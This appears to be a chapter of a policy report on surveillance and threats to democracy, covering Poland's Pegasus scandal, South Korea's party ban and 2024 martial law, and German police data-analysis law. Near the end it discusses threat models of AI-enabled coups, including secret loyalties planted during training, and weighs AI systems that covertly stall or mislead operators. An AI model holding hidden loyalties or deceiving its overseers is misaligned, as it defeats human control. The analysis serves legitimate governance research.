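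The purchase fits domestic surveillance better than defence against authoritarian rivals. The Central Anti-Corruption Bureau (CBA) bought Pegasus, although the domestic intelligence agency (ABW) and the military counterintelligence service (SKW) also used it. Rzeczpospolita's *Komisja śledcza wskazała, kto ponosi polityczną odpowiedzialność za Pegasusa* (2026) reports that Magdalena Sroka, who chaired a later parliamentary inquiry, told the Sejm, the lower house, that Poland could not use Pegasus against Russia, Iran, North Korea, Israel, Ukraine or the United States. If the restriction covered only those countries' phones, officers could still have hacked the phone of a Russian agent who used a Polish number. Even so, the restriction made Pegasus a poor defence against Russia, the authoritarian state that most threatens Poland.

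### The money and the number of targets

The money for Pegasus came mainly from the Justice Fund, which exists to help victims of crime and released prisoners. Prosecutors say Michał Woś, then a deputy justice minister, passed 25 million zloty from the fund to the CBA. They charged him in August 2024 with exceeding his powers, and he did not admit guilt, according to Radio Lublin's *Prokuratura Krajowa przedstawiła zarzuty byłemu wiceministrowi sprawiedliwości* (2024). The inquiry put the purchase price at 33.4 million zloty, about €8 million, and more than 8 million zloty went to an intermediary company, according to Trela's *Komisja śledcza ds. Pegasusa przedstawiła raport. Są zawiadomienia do prokuratury* (2026).

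The CBA was supposed to cover its expenses from its own budget. Gazeta.pl's *Żurek ujawnia kulisy zakupu Pegasusa* reports that Waldemar Żurek, the present justice minister, suspects PiS used the fund to keep the purchase secret. Żurek is a political opponent of PiS, so this is only a plausible guess. State auditors found the transfer in 2018, and journalists then worked out what it had probably paid for.

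Żurek's predecessor, Adam Bodnar, who was also prosecutor general, provided the official count. The services used Pegasus against 578 people between 2017 and 2022, according to TVN24's *Prosecutor General*. The number of targets rose from 6 in 2017 to 100 in 2018, 140 in 2019, 161 in 2020 and a peak of 162 in 2021. The report to parliament did not name the spyware, but a spokeswoman for the prosecutor general confirmed that it was Pegasus, according to Notes from Poland's *Almost 600 people targeted with Pegasus spyware under former Polish government* (2024).

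The 578 targets include people whom the services had good reason to suspect, so the number does not measure abuse. By December 2026 prosecutors had recognized 44 people as victims. That is consistent with PiS's claim that most of the surveillance was ordinary police work, but there may also be victims whom nobody has identified. The count also excludes people who wrote to or spoke with a target.

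Poland targeted only nine people with Pegasus in 2022. NSO told a European Parliament inquiry that it had ended its contracts with two EU countries, which most observers took to be Poland and Hungary. If the observers were right, a foreign company did more to stop the hacking than any Polish institution.

### The hacking of Krzysztof Brejza

Krzysztof Brejza, a member of parliament, ran the centrist Civic Coalition's campaign for the election of 13 October 2019. In December 2021 Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that detects spyware, found that someone had broken into his phone 33 times between 26 April and 23 October 2019. Amnesty International independently confirmed that Pegasus had infected it. Whoever controlled the spyware could have followed the opposition's planning until after the vote.

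During the campaign, PiS-controlled state television broadcast doctored versions of Brejza's text messages to suggest that he had organised online abuse. In December 2023, a court ordered the broadcaster to apologise. Nobody has proved that the messages came from the hacked phone.

The CBA had been investigating false invoices at the town hall in Inowrocław, where Brejza's father was mayor. Prosecutors never charged Brejza, and Sroka's committee found no grounds for using Pegasus against him. Kaczyński denied in 2022 that secretly obtained information had played any part in the campaign.

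PiS beat the Civic Coalition by 16 percentage points, so the hacking probably did not decide who came first. But PiS won only 235 of the 460 seats in the Sejm, and a fairly small shift in votes could have left it without a majority. The hacking's effect is impossible to measure because any advantage would have come from knowing the opponent's plans, and the results cannot show how much that helped.

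### Why the safeguards failed

The prosecutor general and then a judge at Warsaw's regional court had to approve a surveillance request. PiS had merged the posts of prosecutor general and justice minister in 2016, so the first decision fell to Zbigniew Ziobro, a politician whose ministry had paid for the spyware.

The judges saw only the material the service chose to send, and the service did not tell them in its applications that it meant to use Pegasus. They had to give written reasons only if they refused an application. In 2023 Polish courts refused fewer than 1 per cent of all surveillance applications.

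Sroka says the services put "manipulated facts" into their applications, citing the cases of Brejza, a judge, a prosecutor and a former mayor of Sopot. She belongs to the governing coalition, and outsiders cannot check her claim because the applications are secret. But even if she is wrong, a conscientious judge can be misled by an application that leaves out whatever favours the target. Bodnar, citing the state audit office, told parliament that courts should receive all the material available at that stage of a case, according to TVP Info's *Bodnar o Pegasusie*.

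It was also doubtful whether the law allowed such a tool. According to Sroka, the police concluded in 2017 that it did not. In July of that year, Bogdan Święczkowski, then the national prosecutor, issued an opinion that police could use surveillance software under certain conditions. Pegasus also never received the security accreditation it needed, according to notices from the National Prosecutor's Office (*Aktualności Prokuratury Krajowej*).

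Parliament was also poorly placed to oversee the surveillance. PiS had a majority on the Sejm's special services committee and had ended the custom of rotating the chair with the opposition. The committee could question the heads of the services but had no practical way to examine individual operations. After the hacking became public, PiS blocked an inquiry in the Sejm. The opposition-controlled Senate opened its own inquiry but could not compel witnesses to appear.

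Polish law imposed no general duty to tell people afterwards that a service had watched them, though the Constitutional Tribunal had urged parliament in 2006 to introduce one. Brejza learned of his surveillance from researchers in Canada.

#### *Pietrzak and Bychawska-Siniarska*

Before the hacking became known, five Poles, including the lawyer Mikołaj Pietrzak and members of two civil-liberties groups, had complained to the European Court of Human Rights about Poland's surveillance laws. In *Pietrzak and Bychawska-Siniarska and Others v. Poland*, decided on 28 May 2024, the court accepted their complaint without requiring proof that the state had watched them, the same approach it had taken in *Klass*.

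The judges unanimously found three violations of the right to private life. The ordinary surveillance rules lacked adequate safeguards, including effective court review. Phone and internet companies had to store everyone's communications data for possible use by the authorities. A 2016 anti-terrorism act let the head of the ABW order up to three months' surveillance of foreigners without independent approval.

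The case concerned Poland's surveillance law rather than Pegasus itself, and the judges did not decide whether any particular hacking was illegal. The ruling still answers PiS's main defence, that a court approved each use, because the judges found the approval procedure inadequate, among other faults in the law. The ruling came five months after PiS had left office.

### What changed after 2023

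A coalition led by Donald Tusk took power in December 2023. In April 2024, prosecutors sent letters to 31 people they believed Pegasus had targeted, according to The Record's *Current and former Polish officials face probe of alleged spyware abuse*. The prosecutors told recipients that they were witnesses in the investigation and left them to decide whether to go public.

Prosecutors gave this notice at their own discretion, and it has not become a general right. CEO Magazyn Polska's *Prezes UODO* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the head of Poland's data protection office was contesting refusals by the police, the ABW and the CBA to tell people about surveillance, and that the dispute was before a court. Joanna Kluzik-Rostkowska, a member of the parliamentary inquiry, said there was no legal basis for publishing a list of victims and that many of them did not want to be named, according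 to Gazeta.pl's *Kluzik-Rostkowska*.

#### The inquiry

The new Sejm set up its committee of inquiry in January 2024. That September the Constitutional Tribunal, whose judges PiS had chosen, declared the committee's mandate unconstitutional, and several witnesses cited the ruling when they refused to appear. The committee carried on and heard 77 witnesses. In October 2026 it adopted a final report of about 700 pages, which concluded that the purchase of Pegasus and its use against the government's opponents had broken the law.

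It also found that the CBA did not have the passwords to some administrator accounts and that data left Poland. Smalley (2026) reports in *Spyware manufacturer had access to data harvested by former Polish government* that experts from the ABW found the server that infected phones was under the "manufacturer's exclusive control". NSO also had the technical means to access the collected data. Tusk says the company accessed it, but he has not published evidence, and NSO has long maintained that it cannot see its customers' data. Even the possibility of access is a serious failure for a security tool, because the phones of opposition leaders and officials contain information that foreign intelligence services want.

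#### The prosecutions

By December 2026 prosecutors were running three investigations with nine suspects, among them former heads of the CBA, the ABW, the SKW and the police. Woś had been indicted. According to Prokuratura Krajowa's *Aktualności Prokuratury Krajowej* (2026), the former ABW and SKW heads are charged with letting the system operate without security accreditation. Both men deny wrongdoing. It is much easier to prove that officials failed to get a certificate than that they decided to spy on political rivals, an accusation on which no court has yet ruled.

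Ziobro received asylum from Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary, then moved to the United States after Orbán lost power. Poland has asked for his extradition. Święczkowski became president of the Constitutional Tribunal in 2024, and its judges lifted his immunity only in November 2026. Charges against both men were expected in early December, according to Haberler's *Polonya'da Pegasus soruşturmasında Ziobro ve Swieczkowski'ye suçlama bekleniyor* (2026).

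#### The new law

Changing the law took longer than opening investigations. On 4 September 2026 the Sejm approved a bill that strengthens court supervision of surveillance, sets deadlines for destroying material and requires the prosecutor general to publish the number of people watched each year. *Sądy zyskają większą kontrolę nad podsłuchami służb* (Łozińska, 2026) reports that the bill then went to President Karol Nawrocki, whom PiS backs.

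In Woyciechowski's *Lex Kujawa* (2026), a critic objects that the bill ignores the case of Tomasz Szmydt, a Polish judge who fled to Belarus in 2024. His case is a good reason to vet judges who see secret files, but withholding the files from all judges would restore the old problem.

The Tusk government also plans to let the heads of the civilian and military foreign intelligence services collect and process information from international telecommunications traffic (Łozińska 2026, *Służby chcą szerszego dostępu do danych. Są ryzyka?*). Poland faces a real threat from Russia, and the purpose of this power is more clearly defensive than that of the CBA's use of Pegasus. But it would reach many more people than Pegasus did, and a future PiS government could inherit it.

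### Greece, where the government stayed

In 2022 the European Parliament set up a committee to investigate Pegasus and similar spyware. The Polish government refused to meet the committee's members when they visited Warsaw. In its final report in 2023, the committee described Pegasus in Poland as part of a system for watching the opposition and critics. It judged that spyware in Greece was used more opportunistically, for political and financial gain.

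Greece's scandal involved Predator, a rival to Pegasus. In July 2022 Nikos Androulakis, leader of the opposition party PASOK, learned that someone had tried to infect his phone with it. The national intelligence service had also tapped his phone by conventional means, with a prosecutor's approval. Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis had placed that service under his office in 2019. The head of the service resigned in August 2022, as did Mitsotakis's chief aide, who was his nephew. Mitsotakis called the tapping legal but wrong, and the government denied using Predator.

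His party won the 2023 election and stayed in office. In July 2024 a Supreme Court prosecutor cleared the intelligence service of involvement with Predator, and prosecutors charged only four people, all linked to the companies behind it. Critics called this a cover-up, while the government said an independent prosecutor had found no link to the state.

The evidence against the two governments differs, since nobody disputes that the Polish state bought Pegasus. Even so, the comparison suggests that Poland's investigations depended heavily on PiS losing an election. The European Parliament could not make up for a reluctant national government. Monroy notes that the Parliament's report proposed no binding consequences for states that had misused spyware, and that it left out a moratorium under pressure from conservative parties.

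### From 578 phones to automated analysis

Brejza's case is strong evidence that EU membership and a requirement for a judge's signature do not prevent function creep. It is weaker evidence about defence against foreign rivals, because the CBA justified watching him with a corruption inquiry. Its officers did not need to claim that he served Russia, so a stricter definition of a foreign threat would not have protected him.

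Pegasus also involved little AI and was not mass surveillance. An officer had to choose each target, and someone had to review the data taken from the phone. A language model could do much of that review by summarising years of messages and picking out anything embarrassing or useful to a campaign. The government would still have to hack each phone, which remains expensive and depends on flaws that manufacturers keep fixing. The more immediate danger is therefore that a government could learn more from the phones it already hacks.

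## South Korea's party ban of 2014 and martial law of 2024

South Korea has a stronger reason than Poland to give its government defensive powers. It has faced a hostile, heavily armed dictatorship in North Korea since the Korean War ended in an armistice in 1953, and Seoul is within range of the North's artillery. But the military-backed governments that ruled the South for most of the period until 1987 also cited the North when they jailed and tortured democrats. Since 2013, one elected president's government has cited North Korea to ban a party, and another president has cited it to impose martial law.

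### The ban on the Unified Progressive Party

Article 8 of the South Korean constitution lets the government ask the Constitutional Court to dissolve a party whose aims or activities violate the "democratic basic order", a phrase that echoes German law. The clause dates from 1960, and its drafters meant it partly to protect parties from the government. In 1958 the government had closed the Progressive Party by administrative order, and it executed the party's leader the next year. Six of the court's nine judges must now agree to a ban. In Germany either chamber of parliament can also apply for a ban, but in South Korea only the government can, so a president's own party is unlikely to face one.

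The far-left Unified Progressive Party (UPP) won 13 of the National Assembly's 300 seats in 2012 and then split. According to Hyun Lee's *Erosion of Democracy in South Korea* (2014), President Park Geun-hye's government applied to ban the party in November 2013, two months after arresting Lee Seok-ki, a UPP legislator. The government alleged that North Korea had ordered the party to overthrow the state by violent revolution. Its most damaging evidence was an informant's recording of a meeting in May 2013, at which Lee Seok-ki told about 130 people to prepare for war and some of them discussed attacking telephone and fuel facilities.

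On 19 December 2014 the court dissolved the party by eight votes to one. It treated the party's goal of "progressive democracy" as a cover for North Korean-style socialism, NK News reported. By then the UPP held only five seats, as Jackson notes in *The Republic of Korea*. The court's test required a concrete danger to the democratic order, and a party that small could hardly pose one alone. Chief Justice Park Han-chul pointed to the continuing conflict on the peninsula, according to Daily NK. The judges thus counted a foreign patron's strength when assessing the danger from a party that was weak at home. Whether a court may do this is still an open question in Germany.

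Justice Kim Yi-su dissented. He accepted that Lee's group had said dangerous things, but not that it spoke for the party's tens of thousands of members, and he held that the party's programme sought change through elections. The state could prosecute the speakers and was already doing so. He also feared for ordinary members, and cited West Germany's mass investigations of suspected Communists.

The dissent looked stronger a month later, in January 2015, when the Supreme Court acquitted Lee of conspiring to carry out an insurrection and found no proof that the secret revolutionary organisation in the charges existed. It did uphold his nine-year sentence for inciting insurrection. The party applied for a retrial of the ban, but the Constitutional Court of Korea declined to consider the request (*Case on the Retrial of the Decision*, 2016).

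All five of the party's legislators lost their seats, although no statute provided for this. The judges reasoned that a ban would fail its purpose if the dissolved party could keep working through its legislators. Three had represented constituencies, and the president's party won two of those seats in by-elections the following April. Amnesty International's *South Korea* (2014) said the ban raised serious questions about the authorities' commitment to free expression and association. The criminal trial had already dealt with Lee, so the ban mostly punished members and voters who had never attended his meeting.

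### The night of 3 December 2024

Yoon Suk Yeol, a conservative former prosecutor, became president in 2022 and faced an Assembly controlled by the opposition Democratic Party. Late on 3 December 2024 he declared martial law on television, promising to eradicate "pro-North Korean anti-state forces" and to "protect the free constitutional order". His specific complaints were that the opposition kept impeaching officials and had cut his budget, and he cited no North Korean attack.

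| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:27 pm | Yoon declares martial law |
| about 10:50 pm | Police begin to close the Assembly's gates |
| 11:00 pm | A military decree bans all political activity, including the Assembly's, and puts the media under military control |
| about 11:50 pm | Special forces land at the Assembly by helicopter |
| about 12:35 am | Soldiers break windows and enter the main building |
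| 1:01 am | All 190 legislators present vote to end martial law |
| about 1:10 am | Soldiers begin to leave |
| 4:27 am | Yoon announces that he will lift martial law, and the cabinet approves this minutes later |

Prosecutors later counted about 1,600 soldiers and more than 3,000 police officers in the operation. Yoon suspected election fraud, so some soldiers went to the National Election Commission, where they took employees' phones and photographed the computer system. At the Assembly, legislators climbed the perimeter fence to get in, and the opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, broadcast his climb from his phone. Parliamentary staff piled furniture against the doors and sprayed soldiers with fire extinguishers. Eighteen members of Yoon's party joined the vote against him.

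### The removal of Yoon and the trials

The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December, a week after a first attempt failed because most of his party boycotted the vote. On 4 April 2025 the Constitutional Court removed him from office by eight votes to none. According to the verdict, translated in *SPECIAL NOTE*, the judges found no emergency of the kind the constitution requires for martial law. They accepted that the opposition might have abused its impeachment power, having introduced 22 motions. But they held that Yoon could have responded with vetoes and court proceedings, and that he had no right to send soldiers to settle a political dispute.

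Yoon also argued that he had only meant to warn the public. Eungi Hong, in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*, stresses the court's answer that "warning" martial law does not exist in law, and that a president's own sense of crisis is not enough to justify martial law. Loewenstein's theory lacked this limit. Even if a leader sincerely believes that the opposition is destroying democracy, a court can still examine whether the facts support him.

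On 19 February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. Prosecutors are seeking the death penalty on appeal, and the verdict is due on 26 January 2027 (Hwang, 2026, *Two years after martial law*). The Supreme Court has also upheld his seven-year sentence for offences including using presidential guards to resist arrest and falsifying the martial law proclamation (Kim Tong-hyung, 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*).

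In another case, prosecutors accused Yoon of sending drones over Pyongyang in October 2024 to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law. An appeals court upheld a conviction on 4 December 2026 but cut the sentence from 30 years to 23, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026). If the prosecutors are right, Yoon not only exaggerated the danger from North Korea but tried to increase it. If a clash had followed, most people outside the armed forces would have had no way to tell who had started it.

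Yoon's subordinates received long sentences too. The former defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, got 30 years for his part in the insurrection. In September 2026 a court gave five military commanders nine to 18 years, as Yonhap's *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026) reported. Most of these cases are still under appeal.

The Supreme Court has been more cautious about the former prime minister, Han Duck-soo. In November it overturned his 15-year sentence and ordered a retrial. Xinhua's *S. Korea's top court overturns ruling, orders retrial* (2026) reports that the judges upheld the finding that he took part after the declaration, for example by pressing ministers to sign the decree. But they found him not guilty over his conduct beforehand, when he helped summon the cabinet. The next day the Democratic Party, now in power, began pushing to impeach the chief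 justice, according to Han Su-hyeon (2026), in *'내란 우두머리' 1심 무기징역 윤석열…한덕수는 파기환송*.

The left had condemned the 2014 ban on the UPP, but by 2025 its leaders were citing it as a precedent. Jung Chung-rae, who became the Democratic Party's leader that August, argued that if the UPP had deserved dissolution, Yoon's People Power Party deserved it many times over. He proposed a law that would let the Assembly start the process. The People Power Party remains the main opposition.

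### Why martial law failed

The first safeguard was Article 77 of the constitution, which requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of all the Assembly's members demand it. That takes 151 votes and doesn't require a court's approval or any finding about the president's motives. It is one of the simplest checks in any of the cases so far, and it worked within three hours. Its weakness is that the members have to meet to vote, which is why the operation concentrated on the Assembly building. In July 2025 the Assembly changed the law to forbid anyone from obstructing its members' entry under martial law, and to bar soldiers and police from entering without the speaker's permission.

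Thousands of people came to the National Assembly's gates within an hour or two, some old enough to remember the army's massacre of protesters in Gwangju in 1980. They blocked vehicles and helped legislators over the fence. Television and phone broadcasts continued despite the decree, so legislators knew where to go and soldiers knew the country was watching. Officials had discussed cutting power and water to media outlets critical of the government, but nobody did.

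Neither of these would have been enough against troops determined to clear the chamber. The Constitutional Court credited the quick vote to citizens' resistance and to what it called the "passive performance of duties" by soldiers and police. Testimony shows what this meant in practice:

- Colonel Kim Moon-sang, who ran operations at the command that controls Seoul's restricted airspace, withheld clearance for the helicopters because nobody would tell him their purpose. Army headquarters overrode him about 40 minutes after the first request.
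- Kwak Jong-keun, the special forces commander, testified that Yoon telephoned him, said the Assembly lacked a quorum, and told him to break down the doors and drag people out. Kwak said he decided against using force, although an officer under him testified that he had passed the order on.
- Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, of the Capital Defence Command, testified that his superior ordered him to bring legislators out. He called back to say that his unit could not do it, and told reinforcements not to cross the bridge towards the Assembly.
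- Hong Jang-won, the deputy head of the National Intelligence Service, said that Yoon told him to help the military's counterintelligence command round people up. When its commander read him a list of politicians to locate, he stopped writing partway through and gave no help. Yoon denied ordering any arrests.
- Counterintelligence officers on their way to the election commission waited at a distance or stopped to eat, after military lawyers objected to seizing its servers.

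The helicopters' 40-minute delay may have mattered most. Soldiers entered the main building less than half an hour before the vote. If the helicopters had flown at the first request, they would have landed shortly after eleven, when most legislators were still on their way.

There are reasons to discount some of this evidence, since officers facing prison have a strong incentive to say they were reluctant, and the plan was poor. The court that sentenced Yoon to life cited two mitigating factors: he did not seem to have planned very carefully, and he had tried to limit the use of force. But the second is hard to reconcile with the order to break down the doors, and his officers were responsible for at least part of the restraint. Different witnesses also describe the same calls and orders, so they probably did not invent all of it.

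Even so, police sealed the gates, and most senior commanders did much of what they were told. Cho Ji-ho, who was national police chief during martial law, told the appeals court that he deeply regretted not actively opposing the orders (Yoon Min-sik, 2026, *Appellate ruling for Yoon Suk Yeol's insurrection to be made*). Few of those who caused delays openly defied anyone. They asked for an explanation, claimed a practical difficulty or took their time, and Colonel Kim did not know what he was delaying.

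### The argument that AI could replace the people who refused

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the non-profit Forethought argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this safeguard. Like Amodei, they note that anyone who seizes power has so far needed other people's cooperation. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group could seize power without it. Their argument covers company executives as well as heads of state.

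They identify three sources of danger. A leader could openly deploy AI systems loyal to that leader rather than to the law. Someone with access to the training process could give systems a secret loyalty, which might spread as those systems help build their successors. Or a few people in a company or government could have sole access to AI with capabilities far beyond anyone else's, in areas such as strategic planning or cyber operations.

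They therefore propose several protections. Developers should set and publish rules under which their systems refuse to help anyone, including the developers' own executives, seize power illegitimately. Outside auditors should look for hidden loyalties, and strong security should make it hard to tamper with a model unnoticed. Governments should buy from several developers and spread control of military AI among several people. Legislatures and courts should have capable AI too, so that the executive does not outmatch its overseers. They want these rules in place early, while nobody knows who would benefit from not having them.

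The Korean case supports the premise but also shows that the danger is likely to come first from automating office work. Using machines to clear and hold a parliament building would require capable robots as well as capable software. But much of what stalled on 3 December was office work, such as approving a flight, checking whether a seizure was legal and finding 14 people whom the defence minister wanted to be able to arrest. The counterintelligence commander had to ask another agency where they were, and its deputy head declined to help. An automated data analysis system with access to phone and camera records might have located them without involving anyone who could object.

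However, human refusal is not reliable enough to treat as the ideal. South Korean soldiers carried out successful coups in 1961 and 1979 and fired on civilians in Gwangju. A well-designed machine might do better.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter, proposes that developers design AI agents to refuse to break at least the most important laws, even when their principals tell them to. It calls the alternative "AI henchmen", which would do whatever their principals wanted as long as it served the principals' interests. Because the law mostly addresses people, the paper proposes giving AI agents legal duties without giving them rights. It considers the requirement most urgent for agents that exercise government power, because a state could otherwise replace officials who might refuse to break the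 law with software that would never refuse.

Anthropic adopted a related idea in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. The company compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. It asks Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have needed, and to refuse to help with one even if Anthropic makes the request.

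One objection is that an AI system would often have to act before the law is clear. The Constitutional Court took almost four months to rule on Yoon's decree, and an AI system would have had minutes. But some questions in the case were easy. The constitution gives the Assembly the power to end martial law, so an order to stop it from voting could not be lawful, whatever the emergency. A short list of prohibited orders like this one would be easier to apply and test than a general duty to obey the law, although it would catch fewer abuses.

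The objection that a government can change the law first is harder to answer. Hitler's emergency decree of February 1933 had a basis in the Weimar constitution, and an AI system that followed the law would have helped to enforce it. Law-following AI protects much better against a president who breaks the law in one night than against a party that rewrites it over several years.

Military planners worry instead about weapons that stop working while software checks whether an order is legal. That delay would be dangerous for a country that borders North Korea, and an enemy might trigger refusals by feeding the system false information. This is a good reason to require strict refusal only in domestic uses, such as action against a legislature, a court or a crowd of citizens. In those cases, wrongly obeying an order may destroy constitutional government, a much greater harm than the delay a wrongful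 refusal usually causes.

A machine that resists its operators can also be dangerous. Some of the Korean officers pretended to comply, which makes their methods a poor model for AI systems. Engineers could not trust a system that had learned to stall or mislead people whenever it judged their orders illegitimate. It would be safer for the system to refuse openly, record the order and leave any further resistance to people.

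Copies of one model would also tend to refuse or obey together. Suppose a plot needs ten officers, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all ten obey is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 per cent. If ten copies of a single model replace them, and the copies have the same 20 per cent chance of refusing but always make the same choice, the chance that all ten obey is 80 per cent. The model would have to refuse about 89 per cent of the time to give as much protection as the ten officers. This is the best argument for buying from several developers, provided that their models do not share the same flaws.

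Whoever controls a model can also retrain it to comply, which no one could have done to Colonel Cho between the order and his reply. Audits and secure records could reveal such a change, but only to people with the authority to act on what they found. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models and allows specialised ones to follow different rules, so a government's version might not refuse when refusal is most needed.

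## Germany's AI powers for police and intelligence services, 2023 to 2026

On the night of martial law, a South Korean commander had to ask another agency where 14 people were. Several German police forces already have software that an officer could use to find much of that information from a desk. They adopted it to fight ordinary crime, and in 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court set limits on it. In 2026 parliament also voted to give AI tools to the domestic intelligence service, the BfV, which the government defended as a way to protect democracy from Russia and other hostile states.

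### How police software joins databases

Police forces keep their records in separate systems because they collect them for different purposes. In 2017 the state of Hesse bought Gotham, a platform from the American company Palantir, and ran it as hessenDATA. The platform combines records from these systems, links entries about the same person, phone, address or car, and lets an officer search them all at once.

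The Federal Constitutional Court's judgment *Automated data analysis* (2023) describes the data used in a police analysis platform. Three police databases fed the platform automatically. One held law enforcement records, another stored information for future investigations, and the third, ComVor, managed the files for all police proceedings. The platform also drew on telephone records, including lists of phones that had connected to a given mast, and on the contents of seized mobile phones. Officers could add data from other states or, with a court order, from social networks. They did not use the files of the domestic intelligence services.

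Innocent people turn up in the results mainly because case files name more people than the suspect. A file on a burglary also names the victim, the witnesses and whoever called the police. An officer who searches for a name or a number plate sees the people, places, vehicles and cases connected with it, and can follow those links further. If each person in the files is linked to 20 others, the second step from one suspect reaches up to 400 people and the third up to 8,000.

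In December 2022, 2,099 people had access to the software hessenDATA, and the police used it in about 14,000 cases a year. Only specially trained officers could search it, and their access rights varied. Hesse bought the software in 2017 and passed a law regulating its use in 2018, when the police were already using it.

The state government argued that warnings get lost when databases are not connected. Its main example was the National Socialist Underground, whose murders the police failed to recognise as a far-right series. This example is weak support because detectives spent years suspecting the victims' families, and better software might only have given them more data about those families. Domestic intelligence services also held important information about the cell's associates, which hessenDATA would not have included. The platform is easier to defend in cases such as gangs that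 blow up cash machines, where the same cars and phones appear in the files of several police districts.

### The Constitutional Court's judgment of 2023

Eleven people challenged the laws of Hesse and Hamburg with support from the Society for Civil Rights (GFF), a German group that brings test cases. On 16 February 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court held that analysing stored data interferes with the right to informational self-determination of everyone whose data the software processes, even if the police obtained the data lawfully. This is a person's right to decide how others use their data, which the court derived from the constitution in 1983.

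The court treated the analysis as an interference separate from the original data collection, so the analysis needs its own justification. One reason was that the police use the data again, beyond the occasion on which they collected it. The other was that the analysis can produce new knowledge. A witness statement, a phone contact and an old address may each reveal little, but software that combines them can come close to a full profile of a person.

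The law already restricted the reuse of data. The authority that collected data may use it again for the same task and to protect the same interest. To use it for a new purpose, the police need a lead about a comparably serious crime or danger, as if they were collecting the data afresh. The court thought these rules might be too weak for powerful software because they concern where each piece of data came from, not what the pieces reveal together.

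#### What makes an analysis more severe

In its press release on the judgment, *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), the Federal Constitutional Court says that how intrusive an analysis is depends mainly on the data and the method. An analysis is more intrusive if it uses more data, more sensitive data or data about people whom nobody suspects. It is also more intrusive if the software reveals more about a person, makes more mistakes, is more likely to discriminate or reaches its results in ways that are hard to retrace. The judges mentioned self-learning systems, searches that start without a suspect, and software that predicts how dangerous someone is.

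Legislators can therefore choose between strict conditions for using a powerful tool and looser conditions for a limited one:

| What the analysis can do | What it must protect | What the police need first |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal a great deal about people | Particularly weighty interests, such as life, limb or liberty | A sufficiently identifiable danger |
| Intrude less severely | Interests of at least considerable weight | An identifiable danger |
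| Intrude less severely | Particularly weighty interests | Possibly less than an identifiable danger |
| Reveal no more than officers could realistically find by hand, or only locate dangerous places | Depends on the purpose of the original collection | Possibly only compliance with the rules on reuse |

An identifiable danger (*konkretisierte Gefahr*) does not have to be immediate, but the police generally need facts that point to a particular kind of event in the foreseeable future and to particular people who may be involved. For terrorism, it can be enough that someone's own behaviour makes an attack likely. In both cases, officers need these grounds before they search, so they cannot use the most powerful tools just to see whether anything turns up.

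#### Why both laws failed

Neither state had put real limits on the data or the methods. Hamburg had replaced "analysis" with "interpretation" to show that it did not want self-learning software, but the court found this too unclear to restrict anything. Hesse said its officers started only from a crime already committed or suspected, then asked whether similar crimes were likely. The court held that this practice did not meet the threshold either, because it did not require an identifiable danger.

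The court judged the states' laws by what they allowed the police to do, even though software for unlimited analysis was not yet available. This part of the ruling is the most useful for anyone worried about a successor government, because a new minister can change police practice and buy better software without asking parliament.

The court struck down Hamburg's provision, which the police had never used. Hesse could keep using its version until the end of September 2023 on strict conditions. Officers had to suspect a particularly serious crime, expect similar crimes that would endanger life or the state, and put their reasons in writing. They also had to leave out data from phone taps, informants and other intrusive methods.

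The ruling, however, covered only the power to prevent crimes, which accounted for about 12,000 of Hesse's 14,000 cases, and not the power to avert dangers. The court also did not decide whether supervision was adequate or what safeguards self-learning systems need, because the complaints had not argued those points sufficiently. It did require legislators to set the basic limits on data and methods themselves, and authorities to publish any rules that set out further detail.

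### What Hesse and the federal government did next

Hesse rewrote its law in the summer of 2023. The new version links each analysis to a level of danger and narrows the usable data when the danger is less definite. An officer has to start each analysis for a particular reason. The law broadly follows the court's scheme, but the GFF has challenged it too, because it thinks the police can still draw too many uninvolved people into their analyses. North Rhine-Westphalia and Bavaria also use Palantir's software, and the GFF has challenged their laws too.

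Critics also object to depending on an American company for such a sensitive task. Bavaria had the source code examined by a research institute, which said in 2023 that it had found no back doors. The software runs on police systems in Germany, which is much safer than Poland's arrangement with the maker of Pegasus. But a code review covers only the version examined, and a police force that has built years of work around one product would find it hard to replace, even if it came to distrust the supplier.

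The federal coalition that took office in 2025 promised federal security agencies automated data analysis and biometric matching against pictures on the public internet. The interior ministry's drafts that summer proposed giving both powers to the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police. The government also wanted to add similar powers to the code of criminal procedure, which governs investigations of past crimes. Those powers could affect many more people, because German police record more than five million offences a year. Their reach would depend largely on how serious an offence must be before investigators may use the software.

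In September 2026 the Bundestag passed a new law for the Federal Police, who guard borders, airports and railway stations. Leisegang and Biselli (2026) report in *An welchen Stellen Union und SPD die Geheimdienstreform ausbauen* that the law lets the police run biometric recognition on their own camera footage when there is a particular danger.

### The EU AI Act and its exemption

German police also have to follow the European Union's AI Act, whose first bans took effect in February 2025. Police may not rely solely on a person's profile or personality traits when using AI to predict whether that person will commit a crime. Nobody may build or expand a facial recognition database by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or security cameras. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person, preventing a terrorist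 attack or locating someone suspected of a listed serious crime. National law must authorize this use and, except in emergencies, a court or an independent authority must approve it beforehand.

Many other police uses of AI count as high-risk, which brings duties to test the system, keep records and have people oversee it. Those duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest.

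These rules restrict Palantir-style analysis less than the German judgment does. Software that only links records by fixed rules may not meet the Act's definition of AI. The ban on prediction covers only predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits, so a risk score that supports an officer's own assessment of facts linked to a crime remains legal.

Online face matching is a harder problem for the police. A tool can search the whole internet for a face within seconds only if someone has already collected and indexed the pictures, and the Act bans doing that indiscriminately. Officers could search specific websites in a particular case, but that is slower and less useful.

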